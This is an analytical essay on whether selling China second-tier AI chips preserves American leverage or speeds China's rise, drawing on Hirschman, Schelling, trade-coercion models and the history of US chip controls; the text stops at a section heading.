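# Export controls as deterrence: whether selling a rival second-tier technology preserves leverage or speeds its rise

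## What export controls withhold and what second-tier technology is

An export control is a government rule that forbids the sale of specified goods, software or know-how abroad, or requires a license for it. The United States has had such rules in peacetime since 1949, when Congress passed the Export Control Act. Soon afterwards, it and its allies formed COCOM, a committee that restricted sales of sensitive technology to the Soviet bloc. Matthew Pottinger's *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* proposes reviving the committee and aiming it mainly at China. Since 2022, the main dispute over export controls has been about the chips that Chinese companies use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. American companies design the best of these chips, and Chinese companies cannot yet make chips as good.

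Washington can let Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, sell Chinese firms a chip from an older generation, or it can block the sales. If it allows them and China prepares to blockade Taiwan some years later, the United States can threaten to stop the shipments, but China will already have had several years' use of the chips. If it blocks them, China reaches the crisis with less computing power, and the United States has no chip sales to cut off, though it can still offer to begin them. Which position is better depends on how much the chips would have strengthened China in the meantime and how much China would mind losing further shipments.

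Second-tier technology, like the older chip in this example, is a grade below the seller's best but either better than what the rival can make or available in larger numbers.

### Denial and leverage

Denial means withholding technology to keep a rival weaker, whether or not the rival changes its conduct. A laboratory without chips is short of computing power whatever its government does. Leverage is the power to change a rival's conduct by threatening to stop supply or promising to resume it. It works only if the rival believes that good conduct will keep supplies coming.

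A government can use export controls both to hold back a rival and to bargain with it. *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 paper by the consultancy Rhodium Group, separates "foundational" controls, which hold back China's chip and AI development, from "transactional" ones, which are meant to be traded away. It classes the restrictions on chipmaking machines as foundational. Controls on chip-design software, which Washington imposed during the 2025 trade dispute and then withdrew, were transactional. Officials can also reclassify a control after imposing it. Three months after blocking Nvidia's H20 chip, US officials said for the first time that they had always intended to use the ban in negotiations. The ban could not have worked as leverage during those months unless Beijing already knew what would end it.

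The standard account of the underlying trade-off comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, whose *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) distinguished two ways trade produces power. The supply effect is the strength a country gains from its imports, including goods useful in war. The influence effect is the power a country gains over a partner that would be hurt if trade stopped. Any state can halt trade at its own border, so a partner that profits from the trade has a reason to stay on good terms. Hirschman held that this influence grows with the partner's gain from the trade, with how long and painful adjusting to a stoppage would be, and with the strength of the domestic groups that depend on the trade.

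Hirschman's main case was Germany in the 1930s, which steered its trade towards smaller countries in south-eastern Europe. Germany gained the supply effect by importing food and raw materials, and the influence effect because its partners came to rely on the German market. A shipment of Nvidia chips, by contrast, gives China the supply effect and the United States the influence effect. If shipments are cut off, China can still use the chips it already owns. American influence lasts only as long as losing the next shipment would hurt China.

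Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) describes a working paper by David Yang of Harvard and Ernest Liu of Princeton, who model the influence effect, or how much geopolitical power a country can exert by threatening to disrupt trade. They find that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, and that the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. Their result concerns trade as a whole. A country with modest influence overall may still control a chokepoint, and advanced chipmaking has several of these steps with so few suppliers that buyers cannot easily avoid them.

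### AI chips and the machines that make them

Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first built them to draw images, which requires many simple calculations at once. AI systems mainly multiply large tables of numbers, which suits the same hardware. Developers use the chips first for training, in which thousands of them work together for weeks or months to produce a model, and then for inference, in which they run the finished model to answer users' requests. Compute is the processing capacity available for both.

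Two properties of a chip matter most here. One is how fast it calculates. US rules measure this as total processing performance (TPP), which Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, set out as follows:

TPP = 2 × (multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length)

A multiply-accumulate operation is one multiplication and one addition, which is why the formula includes a factor of two. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number, and including it stops a chip from scoring higher just by using less precise numbers. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs about 156 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16, or 4,992.

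The other property is memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between the chip and its memory. A fast processor with slow memory is idle much of the time. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire writes that training needs both high processing performance and high bandwidth, while bandwidth often matters more for inference. Designers can therefore cut one property and keep the other. Nvidia did this with the H20, which it made for the Chinese market. The chip calculates too slowly to be much good for training large models, but it has ample memory bandwidth and is well suited to running them.

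Chips also need software. Most AI developers use Nvidia's chips through its programming platform, CUDA, which has years of accumulated code and tools. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, offers its own platform, CANN, but in mid-2025 Rhodium Group judged CUDA far easier to deploy and maintain. Developers who switch from Nvidia to Huawei chips have to rewrite or translate working code, which is one reason why selling Nvidia chips might create dependence that outlasts the chips. Huawei has been developing translation software to reduce that work.

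Nvidia and Huawei have their best chips made by foundries, companies that manufacture to other firms' designs. Nvidia uses TSMC in Taiwan, the world's most advanced foundry. American rules bar Chinese firms from having advanced AI chips made there, so Huawei relies on SMIC, a foundry in China. The industry labels successive manufacturing processes in nanometres (nm), and a lower number generally means more transistors in the same area. McGuire describes SMIC as stuck at 7nm and points out that the last Nvidia chip made at that level was the A100 of 2020.

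SMIC is held back mainly by its equipment, above all for lithography, the step that prints a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer with light. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older type, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of a much shorter wavelength and can print finer patterns in a single pass. A foundry can reach 7nm with DUV machines by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra pass adds cost and opportunities for error. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. It does not ship them to China, though some DUV machines still go there, according to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*.

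A government that wants to restrict a rival can withhold finished chips, access to foundries, or the machines the rival would need to make its own chips. Restricting the machines while selling some chips could keep the rival buying chips for longer. Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, discusses a version of this, a "jet-engine strategy" in which the United States and its allies restrict tools and components to prolong China's reliance on imports. He concedes that export controls usually delay a rival's progress and rarely prevent it.

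### Which chips count as second-tier

Nvidia's H200 easily fits the definition. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, it belongs to the company's Hopper family, two generations behind the leading Rubin chips. Yet it has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C, which AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), the source of these figures, treats as China's best chip. The gap may be larger in practice. McGuire cites researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who found that the 910C delivered only 60% of the performance of the H100, a close relative of the H200 with less memory bandwidth.

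The H20 is a less obvious example of second-tier technology. It has less than a sixth of the H200's processing power and well below that of Huawei's 910C. It qualifies because of its memory, its software and the number of chips Nvidia can supply. Chinese production falls furthest short in quantity. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply performance per chip by the number of chips and expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. Importing a chip whose specifications Huawei could match may therefore still add a great deal to China's computing capacity.

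Second-tier status is temporary because it depends on what the rival can make. Huawei's 2025 roadmap included no chip that would surpass the H200 before the last quarter of 2027, but the company presented a faster schedule in September 2026.

### From a sliding scale to a fixed limit

Before 2022, American governments generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead of China in important technologies. They allowed sales of older grades and raised the permitted level as the frontier advanced. AI Frontiers recounts, for instance, that when the first Trump administration restricted sales to Chinese chipmakers in 2018, it cut off only a limited set of the newest machines and targeted particular companies. One traditional argument for this restraint was "foreign availability", the idea that if a rival can already get an equivalent product elsewhere, a ban costs the seller revenue without depriving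 the rival of anything.

Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, rejected the practice in a speech on 16 September 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022). He described the old approach as a "sliding scale" under which the United States needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". He argued that the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" because so many other capabilities rest on advanced logic and memory chips. He also pointed to the sanctions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine as evidence that export controls could harm an adversary and wear down its forces over time.

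Three weeks later the Commerce Department put the new aim into rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced licence requirements for advanced AI chips and for goods destined for Chinese supercomputers. The rules also restricted equipment for Chinese factories that made logic chips at 16 or 14nm and below, or memory chips beyond set levels, with a presumption that Chinese-owned factories would be refused licences. Americans also needed a licence to support production at such factories.

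The Bureau justified the controls by saying that China used these technologies to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. The announcement did not offer to lift the chip controls if China behaved differently, so they are denial in the sense defined above. A narrower measure issued the same day did contain a conditional threat. If a foreign government kept American inspectors from checking how a company used its imports, that company could be put on the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations that need special licences to buy controlled goods.

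A fixed limit stays the same as technology advances, so the permitted grade falls further behind. The 2022 chip threshold was a fixed limit, a policy Rhodium Group calls "freeze-in-place". A sliding scale rises over time to keep the rival a set distance behind. Sullivan measured that distance from the American frontier, whereas Rhodium Group describes a scale that would rise as Huawei's own chips improved.

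Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit processing speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years. If that pace continues and a government freezes its export limit at today's best chip, the seller's best chip after *t* years will be 2 to the power *t*/1.43 times as fast as the best chip it can export. After five years, that is about 11 times as fast. If the government instead always permitted two-year-old chips, the gap would stay at about 2.6 times.

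The size of the gap depended on the details of the rules. The October 2022 limit applied only to chips with both a TPP of at least 4,800, just below the A100's score, and a data connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the processing power of its banned H100 but had a slower connection. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that under this first version of the rules, the best American chip of 2025 would have had 3.54 times the TPP of the best exportable one. Later versions closed the loophole and lowered the thresholds, and the ratio reached 23.6. Permission to sell the H200 brought it back to 3.54. These ratios compare single chips and assume that buyers in China obey the rules and have no comparable supplier elsewhere, so they overstate the disadvantage of a country that smuggles chips or rents them abroad.

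Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* covers most of the events after the 2022 rules. Washington tightened those rules in October 2023 and in January 2025 announced a worldwide licence requirement, which the Trump administration later declined to enforce. The administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. In September, Chinese regulators reportedly told large technology firms to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, according to Quartz's *China is banning its tech firms from buying Nvidia's chips*. President Donald Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and a licensing rule followed in January 2026. On 16 November 2026 the administration issued a rule on foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies, and the next day Nvidia said it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China.

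## How the threat of a cutoff can deter

Once Nvidia stopped shipping Hopper chips to China in November 2026, the United States could no longer threaten to stop the shipments. How much influence a government loses this way depends on how threats work, much of which the American economist Thomas Schelling explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966). The book is about military force, but its reasoning also applies to trade.

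### Schelling's conditions

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling distinguishes brute force, which succeeds when it is used to overcome an opponent's strength, from coercion, which influences the opponent's choices and works best while the harm is still only a prospect. He uses prison as an example. If the purpose is to keep criminals off the streets, success means locking many of them up, but if it is to frighten people out of crime, success means having few to lock up. Denying a rival chips is like confinement, while using the chip supply as leverage is like threatening a sentence, so a government that has to carry out the cutoff has failed to deter.

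A threat deters only if carrying it out would hurt the rival and the rival believes the other side would do so. The rival must also believe it can avoid the penalty by complying.

For a threat to deter, the harm has to reach whoever makes the decision. Schelling observes that the early air raids on London could terrify the people under them but were mainly a cause of inefficiency for Churchill's government. Similarly, a chip cutoff that cripples a Chinese cloud company might seem like a tolerable delay to the leadership in Beijing.

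Schelling's chapter *The Art of Commitment* points out that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener believes that stopping will save him. Schelling had been using the vague threat of his anger to make one of his children behave, until another child remarked that he was already angry, and the threat stopped working. Export controls have the same limitation, because a government cannot threaten to impose a penalty that it has already imposed. It can only threaten to increase the penalty or to keep it in place.

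Schelling also holds that coercion needs some common interest between the two sides. Suppose the United States gains from every chip China lacks, however China behaves. Beijing then has reason to doubt that good conduct would keep sales going, because Washington has a reason to stop them anyway.

Schelling coined the word "compellence" for threats meant to make an opponent do something, while deterrence is meant to stop him from starting. A country can deter by preparing a penalty and waiting, but to compel it usually has to impose the penalty until the opponent acts, so it needs a penalty that it can bear for some time and stop afterwards.

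The threat of a cutoff can be used to compel a country to reverse an action or to deter it from acting. In June 1945 French troops occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Harry Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley. The army depended completely on those supplies, and Thomas Schelling reports that the threat worked. He admired the method because it gave the French no act of violence to answer. He also observed that a supply cutoff has little effect in the first days, which is a drawback when trying to deter an attack that might be over in weeks.

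### What peacetime controls use up

Jared McKinney, who teaches at the US Air War College, applies this reasoning to chips in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (2024). McKinney argues that the more technology the West bars from China in peacetime, the smaller the shock when a war ends all access. Bans leave China with less to lose. They also push Chinese firms to find substitutes, so the goods still on sale matter less to them. McKinney doubts that advocates of export controls understand this.

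McKinney makes this argument about the loss of chips made in Taiwan, in an essay that mainly defends a proposal to disable the island's chip plants if China invades. The argument applies equally to American chips, most of which are made in the same plants. But McKinney considers only how a cutoff would harm China. A full account would also include the computing power China would gain, before any crisis, from goods that export controls would otherwise block, because that power could make a war less damaging to China.

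### The trade-off as an inequality

A simple model puts them together. Let G be what a rival expects to gain from an attack, M the military cost it expects to pay, and L the loss it would suffer from a cutoff. A cutoff might come whether or not the rival attacks, so there are two probabilities: q₁ if it attacks and q₀ if it does not. Attacking is then worth G − M − q₁L to the rival, and holding back is worth −q₀L. The rival does better by holding back if

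M + p × L > G, where p = q₁ − q₀

So p measures how much likelier the attack makes the cutoff. A cutoff that would come anyway deters nothing, however much it hurts.

Selling technology beforehand changes both terms on the left. It adds some amount to L, because the rival now has more to lose, and it takes an amount A from M, because the rival is stronger when it fights. If p and G stay the same, selling aids deterrence only if

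p × (added L) > A

Suppose the rival puts the chance of a cutoff at 70% if it attacks and 30% if it does not, so the difference, p, is 0.4. If sales add 100 to L, they add 40 to the expected loss from attacking. If A is 25, selling strengthens deterrence because 40 is more than A. If a stockpile halves the loss that sales add, the expected loss from attacking rises by only 20, which is less than A, so selling weakens deterrence. The numbers here and in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

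| Situation | q₁ | q₀ | p | Added L | p × added L | Effect when A = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 100 | 40 | Selling aids deterrence |
| Rival has a stockpile | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 50 | 20 | Selling weakens it |
| Rival expects a cutoff anyway | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | Selling weakens it |
| Stockpile, but clear threat and clear assurance | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 50 | 40 | Selling aids deterrence |

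Lowering q₀ by a tenth does as much for deterrence as raising q₁ by a tenth. Schelling thought that governments say a good deal about what they will do if an adversary misbehaves but too little about what conduct would satisfy them. American policy on chips has probably kept q₀ high. In 2025 the United States banned sales of the H20 to China, though China had not attacked anyone, and lifted the ban within about three months. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that chips might stop arriving however China behaved towards Taiwan.

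Raising q₁ has its own difficulties, since a cutoff also hurts the seller. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, note that a seller who stops supplying one country has to find other buyers, perhaps at a lower price, and may not carry out the threat. A government that threatens many countries over many years has more reason to follow through, because letting one target off would encourage the others to defy it.

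The inequality treats p as independent of how much the seller sells, which is doubtful. Larger sales give American chipmakers more reason to lobby against a cutoff, which lowers q₁. If the chips turn out to be valuable to the Chinese military, Washington will be tempted to stop selling them whatever China does, which raises q₀. Both effects reduce p. A and the added L also differ in timing, since A depends on everything the seller has already delivered and the added L depends on deliveries still to come.

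### What sets the size of the loss

The loss from a cutoff depends on how much the buyer relies on the supplier and how easily it can turn to others. Economists often represent this with a constant-elasticity model, in which a producer combines similar goods from several suppliers. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in the ratio of two suppliers' goods when their relative price changes by 1%. A high σ means buyers switch easily.

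The model has a price index, which is the lowest cost of obtaining one unit of the combined input. To calculate it, one adds up a term for each supplier and raises the sum to the power 1/(1 − σ). Each supplier's part of the sum equals its share of the buyer's spending. Removing a supplier with spending share s therefore leaves a fraction 1 − s of the sum, and

new price index = old price index × (1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

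With σ = 3, losing a supplier that accounts for half of the buyer's spending multiplies the index by 1.41. The multiple rises to 3.16 if the supplier accounts for 90% of spending, and to 10 if it accounts for 99%. The formula holds only when σ is above 1; otherwise, the buyer cannot produce at all without the missing supplier.

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses this relation to measure coercive power. It sets σ at 6 for foreign suppliers of goods and non-financial services, and at 1.78 for suppliers of financial services. At a 90% share, the price rises by about 58% with the first value and to 19 times its original level with the second. Ease of substitution can thus matter as much as market share. Nvidia's software matters for the same reason, because having to rewrite code for Huawei's chips lowers σ, while Huawei's translation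 tools raise it.

A large rise in chip prices may do little harm to a country's economy as a whole. If AI chips were 1% of what a country's producers spent on inputs, and that share stayed fixed as prices changed, multiplying the chip price index by 3.16 would raise their total costs by only about 1.2%. A government that badly wanted Taiwan would be unlikely to give it up to avoid that increase. The case for leverage therefore depends on chips mattering far more than their share of spending suggests, because other inputs cannot replace them. Financial services can matter in this way. Most countries spend little on them, but Clayton and colleagues find that they are a major source of American power because the United States and its allies supply nearly all of them in many countries and the alternatives are poor.

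Clayton and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper that for restrictions on advanced chips to be powerful, the United States must control a large share of the world's supply, other chips must be relatively poor substitutes, and chips must strongly affect the productivity of the firms that lose them. Second-tier chips meet the condition about substitutes less well than the best chips do, because they are closer to what the rival can already make. Selling them instead of the best chips therefore reduces both A and the added L, and whether that improves the bargain depends on which falls faster.

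The loss from a cutoff also changes over time. Clayton and colleagues model the medium run, in which firms have time to rearrange their purchases but a country does not have time to build a new industry. The loss could be greater in the first weeks, when orders and designs still depend on the missing supplier, and smaller after several years. Their model also assumes that firms use up inputs and buy them again. Chips last for years, so a buyer that already has many of them would feel a cutoff later than the formula implies.

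### How a target defends itself

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman coined the term "weaponized interdependence" for a government's use of global economic networks to coerce others. Targeted countries can anticipate this coercion, and Clayton and colleagues build their 2026 model around that foresight.

In the model, every government first sets taxes, subsidies and restrictions for its own firms. A dominant state, the hegemon, then makes take-it-or-leave-it demands on foreign firms and threatens to cut off the inputs it controls if they refuse. Firms produce after that. A firm accepts a demand only if complying leaves it at least as well off as losing the inputs, so the hegemon can extract at most the difference between what the firm earns with full access to them and what it would earn with none.

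The hegemon wants that gap to be wide, so it gains from anything that leaves the target worse off without its products. The target's government, by contrast, wants its firms to earn as much as possible if they have to refuse. To achieve this, it can subsidise a domestic alternative or restrict imports of the hegemon's product, so that the alternative gains customers and improves with use. Chinese regulators may have had a similar purpose when they reportedly discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips in 2025.

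In the simplest version of the model, which concerns financial services, the target cuts itself off completely because the hegemon takes the whole gain from trade, leaving the target no reason to take part. Clayton and colleagues describe full separation as an extreme outcome and expect only a tendency towards it in general. They also find that defence need not be expensive, because coercive power rises steeply as a supplier nears complete control. With σ = 3, a cutoff multiplies the price index by 3.16 if the supplier's share is 90%, but by 2.24 if it is 80%. A country can therefore gain a good deal of security from a modest second source.

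In the model, a hegemon can also gain from selling cheaply, because low export prices win foreign customers and discourage other countries from building alternatives, which leaves them more exposed to a cutoff later. Clayton and colleagues suggest that China could therefore benefit from subsidising its manufactured exports. Supporters of selling American chips to China expect those sales to have a similar effect on China.

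A hegemon can do better still by committing to take only a small part of the target's gains from trade, because other countries then have less reason to break away. For chips, this would mean threatening a cutoff only over grave acts such as an attack, and not in ordinary trade disputes. Such restraint would lower q₀ and slow the erosion of L.

In the model's basic form, the hegemon wants payments, and the inputs it sells do not make the target more dangerous, so nothing corresponds to A. The empirical estimates use 2019 trade data and treat all goods and non-financial services as one group, so they cannot isolate the effect of chips. They do show that a hegemon has less power over a large economy that, like China's, makes most of what it uses.

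### Rivals that expect more conflict

The inequality assumes that a rival weighs one decision by itself. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that states also look ahead to later disputes. He developed a game-theoretic model of this in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (1998) and expanded it into a book, *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999). The book combines the model with statistical analysis and case studies, including Russia's dealings with the newly independent states around it and American efforts to stop nuclear proliferation in Korea.

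In Drezner's account, a government that expects frequent clashes with another country worries about which side gains more from each clash and about its reputation for toughness. It is quick to impose sanctions, but it resists yielding to them because a concession would weaken it in the next dispute. Paradoxically, adversaries use economic coercion often and seldom gain much by it, while allies use it reluctantly and can gain a great deal. Truman's success in the Aosta Valley fits this pattern, since France was an ally.

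China and the United States expect further conflict, and this expectation would affect the inequality in several ways. It raises q₀, because Beijing assumes that supplies will eventually end. It lowers L, because Chinese firms prepare for a cutoff. It also makes appearing to yield more damaging, which has the same effect as a larger G.

Still, Drezner's finding concerns concessions, and deterrence requires less of the target. A government that gives in after a penalty has begun does so publicly, while one that drops a plan to attack never has to admit it had one. Schelling regards this as one of the main advantages of deterrence over compellence. The record of sanctions is also a poor guide to threats that worked, since no sanction is imposed when a threat succeeds. But supporters of leverage also cannot easily point to attacks that a threatened cutoff prevented.

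### Blockades and lesser crises

A full war between China and the United States would end chip sales even if Washington had never threatened a cutoff. The United States would not supply a country it was fighting, and combat around Taiwan would probably stop production at the plants that make Nvidia's chips. The probability q₁ is therefore close to 1. The prospect of losing this trade may still restrain China, but an announced threat adds little.

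A blockade of Taiwan, or the seizure of a small outlying island, differs from an invasion because sales might well continue. If a cutoff would cause a loss of 100, a credible warning that raised the chance of a cutoff from 20% to 70% would add 50 to the expected cost of acting. The military cost of these moves is also lower than that of an invasion, so the economic loss makes up more of the total.

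Pham and Scholten (2026) instead argue in *The Chain of Peace* that trade deters war when it runs through chokepoints for which a country has no substitute, and that the volume of trade matters much less. Russia redirected its energy exports after 2022, but a country that seized Taiwan's chip plants could not run them without foreign machines, software and chemicals. They consider this deterrent most effective against full-scale war. They think it can also deter blockades and other pressure short of war, but only if policymakers credibly signal which Chinese decisions would bring retaliation and which reversals would earn a reward. The two views are compatible, since dependence can raise the economic cost of a large war even if no one issues a warning.

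That condition is hard to meet. Schelling describes how a child told to stay out of the water sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then begins to wade. China could start by inspecting a few ships bound for Taiwan, then inspect more of them and hold them for longer. Each step might seem too small to justify a cutoff that would cost American companies a large market. A cutoff also takes time to hurt, and a government that doubts the other side will keep it up may wait it out. So the threat is most useful in crises where its trigger is hardest to define.

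Pham and Scholten agree with McKinney that broad controls erode the dependence that deterrence relies on. They admit that their argument assumes a risk of conflict spread over many years. Someone who expected a war soon, and little danger afterwards, might prefer to keep China weaker now and accept the loss of leverage later. They also object to the repeated reversals in American policy, because controls gain time only if the government enforces them consistently.

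### Offering to lift controls

A government that has already barred its technology from a rival can still offer to supply that technology. David Baldwin, whose *Economic Statecraft* (1985) is a standard work on economic pressure, distinguished positive sanctions from negative ones. In Clayton and colleagues' account of the distinction, a government making a positive threat offers a benefit and withholds it if the target refuses to comply, while a government making a negative threat only punishes. Lifting an export control is a positive sanction when it depends on what the rival does.

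The inequality also covers this case, because it depends on how much more likely the rival is to be supplied if it holds back than if it attacks. A government can create that difference by promising to start sales as well as by threatening to end them. The promise has an advantage over existing sales, because the rival gains no strength from the chips until the seller delivers them.

That advantage lasts longest when the demand is for a single act. For example, the United States could lift a control in exchange for China lifting a restriction, and both sides could check the result. Deterrence, by contrast, requires a rival to hold back for years. If the reward is a flow of chips, the seller has to keep delivering them, and the promise soon becomes ordinary sales backed by a threat of cutoff. Schelling observed that when compliance takes time, the side making the demand needs a guarantee,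 a hostage or a penalty that it can impose again.

The terms of a threatened cutoff have to be clear in advance, and the October 2022 chip controls offered none. Pham and Scholten recommend narrower controls with expiry dates and stated conditions for removal. These would preserve the rival's incentive to cooperate but would be somewhat less effective at denying it technology, since they could expire while the rival is still dangerous.

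Expected conflict hinders rewards as well as penalties. Drezner (1999), in *The trouble with carrots*, considers it alongside transaction costs, the effort and expense of reaching and enforcing a deal. A state that thinks it may soon have to fight will hesitate to supply something useful in war, and the recipient will wonder whether deliveries would continue.

Clayton and colleagues find that offers of a benefit do less than threats to drive firms towards substitutes, because an offer does not make refusal more painful. But Chinese chipmakers have already spent years working on substitutes under the controls that Washington would offer to lift. The better their chips become, the less the offer is worth. The offer is also worth less if Beijing discourages Chinese companies from buying the chips that Washington allows to be sold.

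## Which kinds of access can be taken back

Washington can stop future shipments of chips, but it cannot repossess chips already delivered. How much a cutoff hurts therefore depends on how the rival gets its computing power. Chinese companies can buy finished chips, have a foreign foundry make chips they designed, buy chipmaking machines for factories in China, or rent time on chips in someone else's data centre. A company that rents all its computing power loses it when the supplier ends the contract, while one that owns its chips loses only future deliveries.

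### Chips that keep working

In September 2025, Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* compared AI chips to generators. An electricity company can raise its price or cut off a customer, but a generator's manufacturer can't control how the owner uses it. On this view, selling chips gives China a lasting resource but gives the United States only brief leverage over China.

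Suppose a buyer adds one million chips a year for three years and expects to continue, but then the supply stops. A year later, it has three million chips instead of the expected four million, a shortfall of 25%. After two years, it has three million instead of five million, a shortfall of 40%. These figures assume that no chips wear out. If a tenth of the stock failed each year, the shortfalls would be 29% and 46%.

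If a buyer purchases chips at a steady rate for *n* years and none wear out, then *t* years after a cutoff its stock is a fraction *t*/(*n* + *t*) smaller than if sales had continued. The longer sales have gone on, the smaller this fraction is. After six years of sales, the buyer owns twice as many chips as it did after three, and one year after a cutoff it is only 14% short.

The loss is larger if the buyer's purchases had been growing. One year after the cutoff, a buyer whose purchases had doubled every year would have 53% less computing power than it expected. Better chips have a similar effect. Nvidia's chips have lately become about 1.6 times as fast each year, so a buyer that always received the latest grade would be 45% short after one year and 68% short after two. Under a fixed limit, the buyer gets the same grade every year, and the shortfalls stay at 25% and 40%. A sliding scale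 therefore gives the seller more to withhold, but it also leaves the buyer with about 75% more computing power on the day of the cutoff than a fixed limit would, if both start with the same grade.

A buyer that expects a cutoff can stockpile. With an extra million chips in a warehouse, the buyer in the example would stay at its expected level for a year after the cutoff and be only 20% short after two years. But stored chips sit unused while better ones come out.

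The seller could also withhold repairs and software updates. Without them, chips still run existing programs, but their owner loses fixes and support for newer methods and has to find its own spare parts. American officials have been cautious about going this far. In May the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) restated that companies with Chinese parents need licences for advanced chips, but it did not require data centres to switch off the chips they already had. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), operators who otherwise follow the rules may go on using, storing and servicing those chips until further notice.

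### The cost of leaving CUDA

Supporters of chip sales expect CUDA, the software platform Nvidia has developed for nearly two decades, to keep Chinese firms buying Nvidia's chips and to deprive Huawei's platform of users.

After a cutoff, a company's existing Nvidia chips would keep running its CUDA code. The company would have to rewrite code only for new chips it bought elsewhere, and it could start with the easiest work. DeepSeek has begun to divide its work this way. Just Security describes it as dependent on American chips for training while it adapts its software to run finished models on Chinese ones.

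Some American companies have moved away from CUDA without political pressure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started on Nvidia chips, then moved most of its computing to other hardware, including chips from Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind trains its Gemini models on Google's own chips. Just Security argues that if these companies could do it, Chinese ones with strong national incentives probably can too.

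Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, a February 2025 essay by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, shows a weakness in the comparison. TSMC makes the chips that Google and Amazon design, so these companies changed their software without giving up the best manufacturing. Google had been developing its own chips for a decade. A Chinese company that switches to Huawei has to change its software and also give up the best manufacturing. Thompson also points to AMD, an American competitor of Nvidia whose poor software has held back good chips. He still thinks Chinese technology companies have the motive and skill to make Huawei's chips a serious alternative, especially for inference. CUDA makes a sudden switch difficult, but a company that has been preparing for years has already done part of the work.

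### Foundries and chipmaking machines

A company that relies on a foreign foundry keeps its designs after a cutoff, but its engineers have to adapt them before another foundry can make the chips, because foundries differ in the dimensions and layout of their transistors. A less advanced foundry will also produce a worse chip. Huawei had to switch to SMIC after President Trump barred it from TSMC in 2020. The cutoff left Huawei with inferior manufacturing, but it also gave SMIC an important customer that had no alternative.

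Chipmaking machines are harder to take back than chips in one respect, because they keep producing chips. Suppose a country imports enough machines each year to make another million chips annually. It makes one million chips in the first year, two million in the second and three million in the third, or six million in total. If imports then stop but the old machines keep running, it makes three million chips in the fourth year instead of four million. Its total is nine million instead of ten million, or 10% below plan. After a second year without new machines, its total is 20% below plan.

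But the old machines may not keep running. Pottinger writes that chip plants rely every day on equipment, engineering help, consumables and software from American, Japanese and other foreign companies. His point is that China could not easily run Taiwan's plants after an invasion, but SMIC's imported machines need outside support too. If losing that support halved output each year, the country in the example would be 25% below plan after one year and 45% below after two. How fast output actually fell would depend on the country's stock of spare parts and how many repairs its own engineers could manage.

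Congress may give the US government more control over the servicing of chipmaking machines in China. The Match Act would restrict sales of these machines to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that an earlier version would have stopped companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines there. The version that congressional leaders cleared in early December 2026 for the annual defence bill would require the companies to ask for US permission. The softer version is better for leverage because Washington could threaten to withdraw permission it had granted. Carrying out that threat would be costly for ASML, which expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

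The table compares the four kinds of access using the examples above. It assumes three years of steady growth before the cutoff and no replacement supplier.

| Access | On the day supply stops | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Chips it owns | Installed chips keep working | 25% fewer chips than expected |
| Manufacture at a foreign foundry | Finished chips keep working, but no more arrive | 25% fewer chips than expected, or less of a shortfall if another foundry can make the design |
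| Chipmaking machines, with servicing still allowed | Factories keep producing | 10% fewer chips than expected |
| Chipmaking machines, with parts and servicing stopped | Factories produce until something fails | 25% fewer chips than expected, if output halves |
| Rented computing | All of it is gone | All of it is still gone |

### Selling chips while withholding machines

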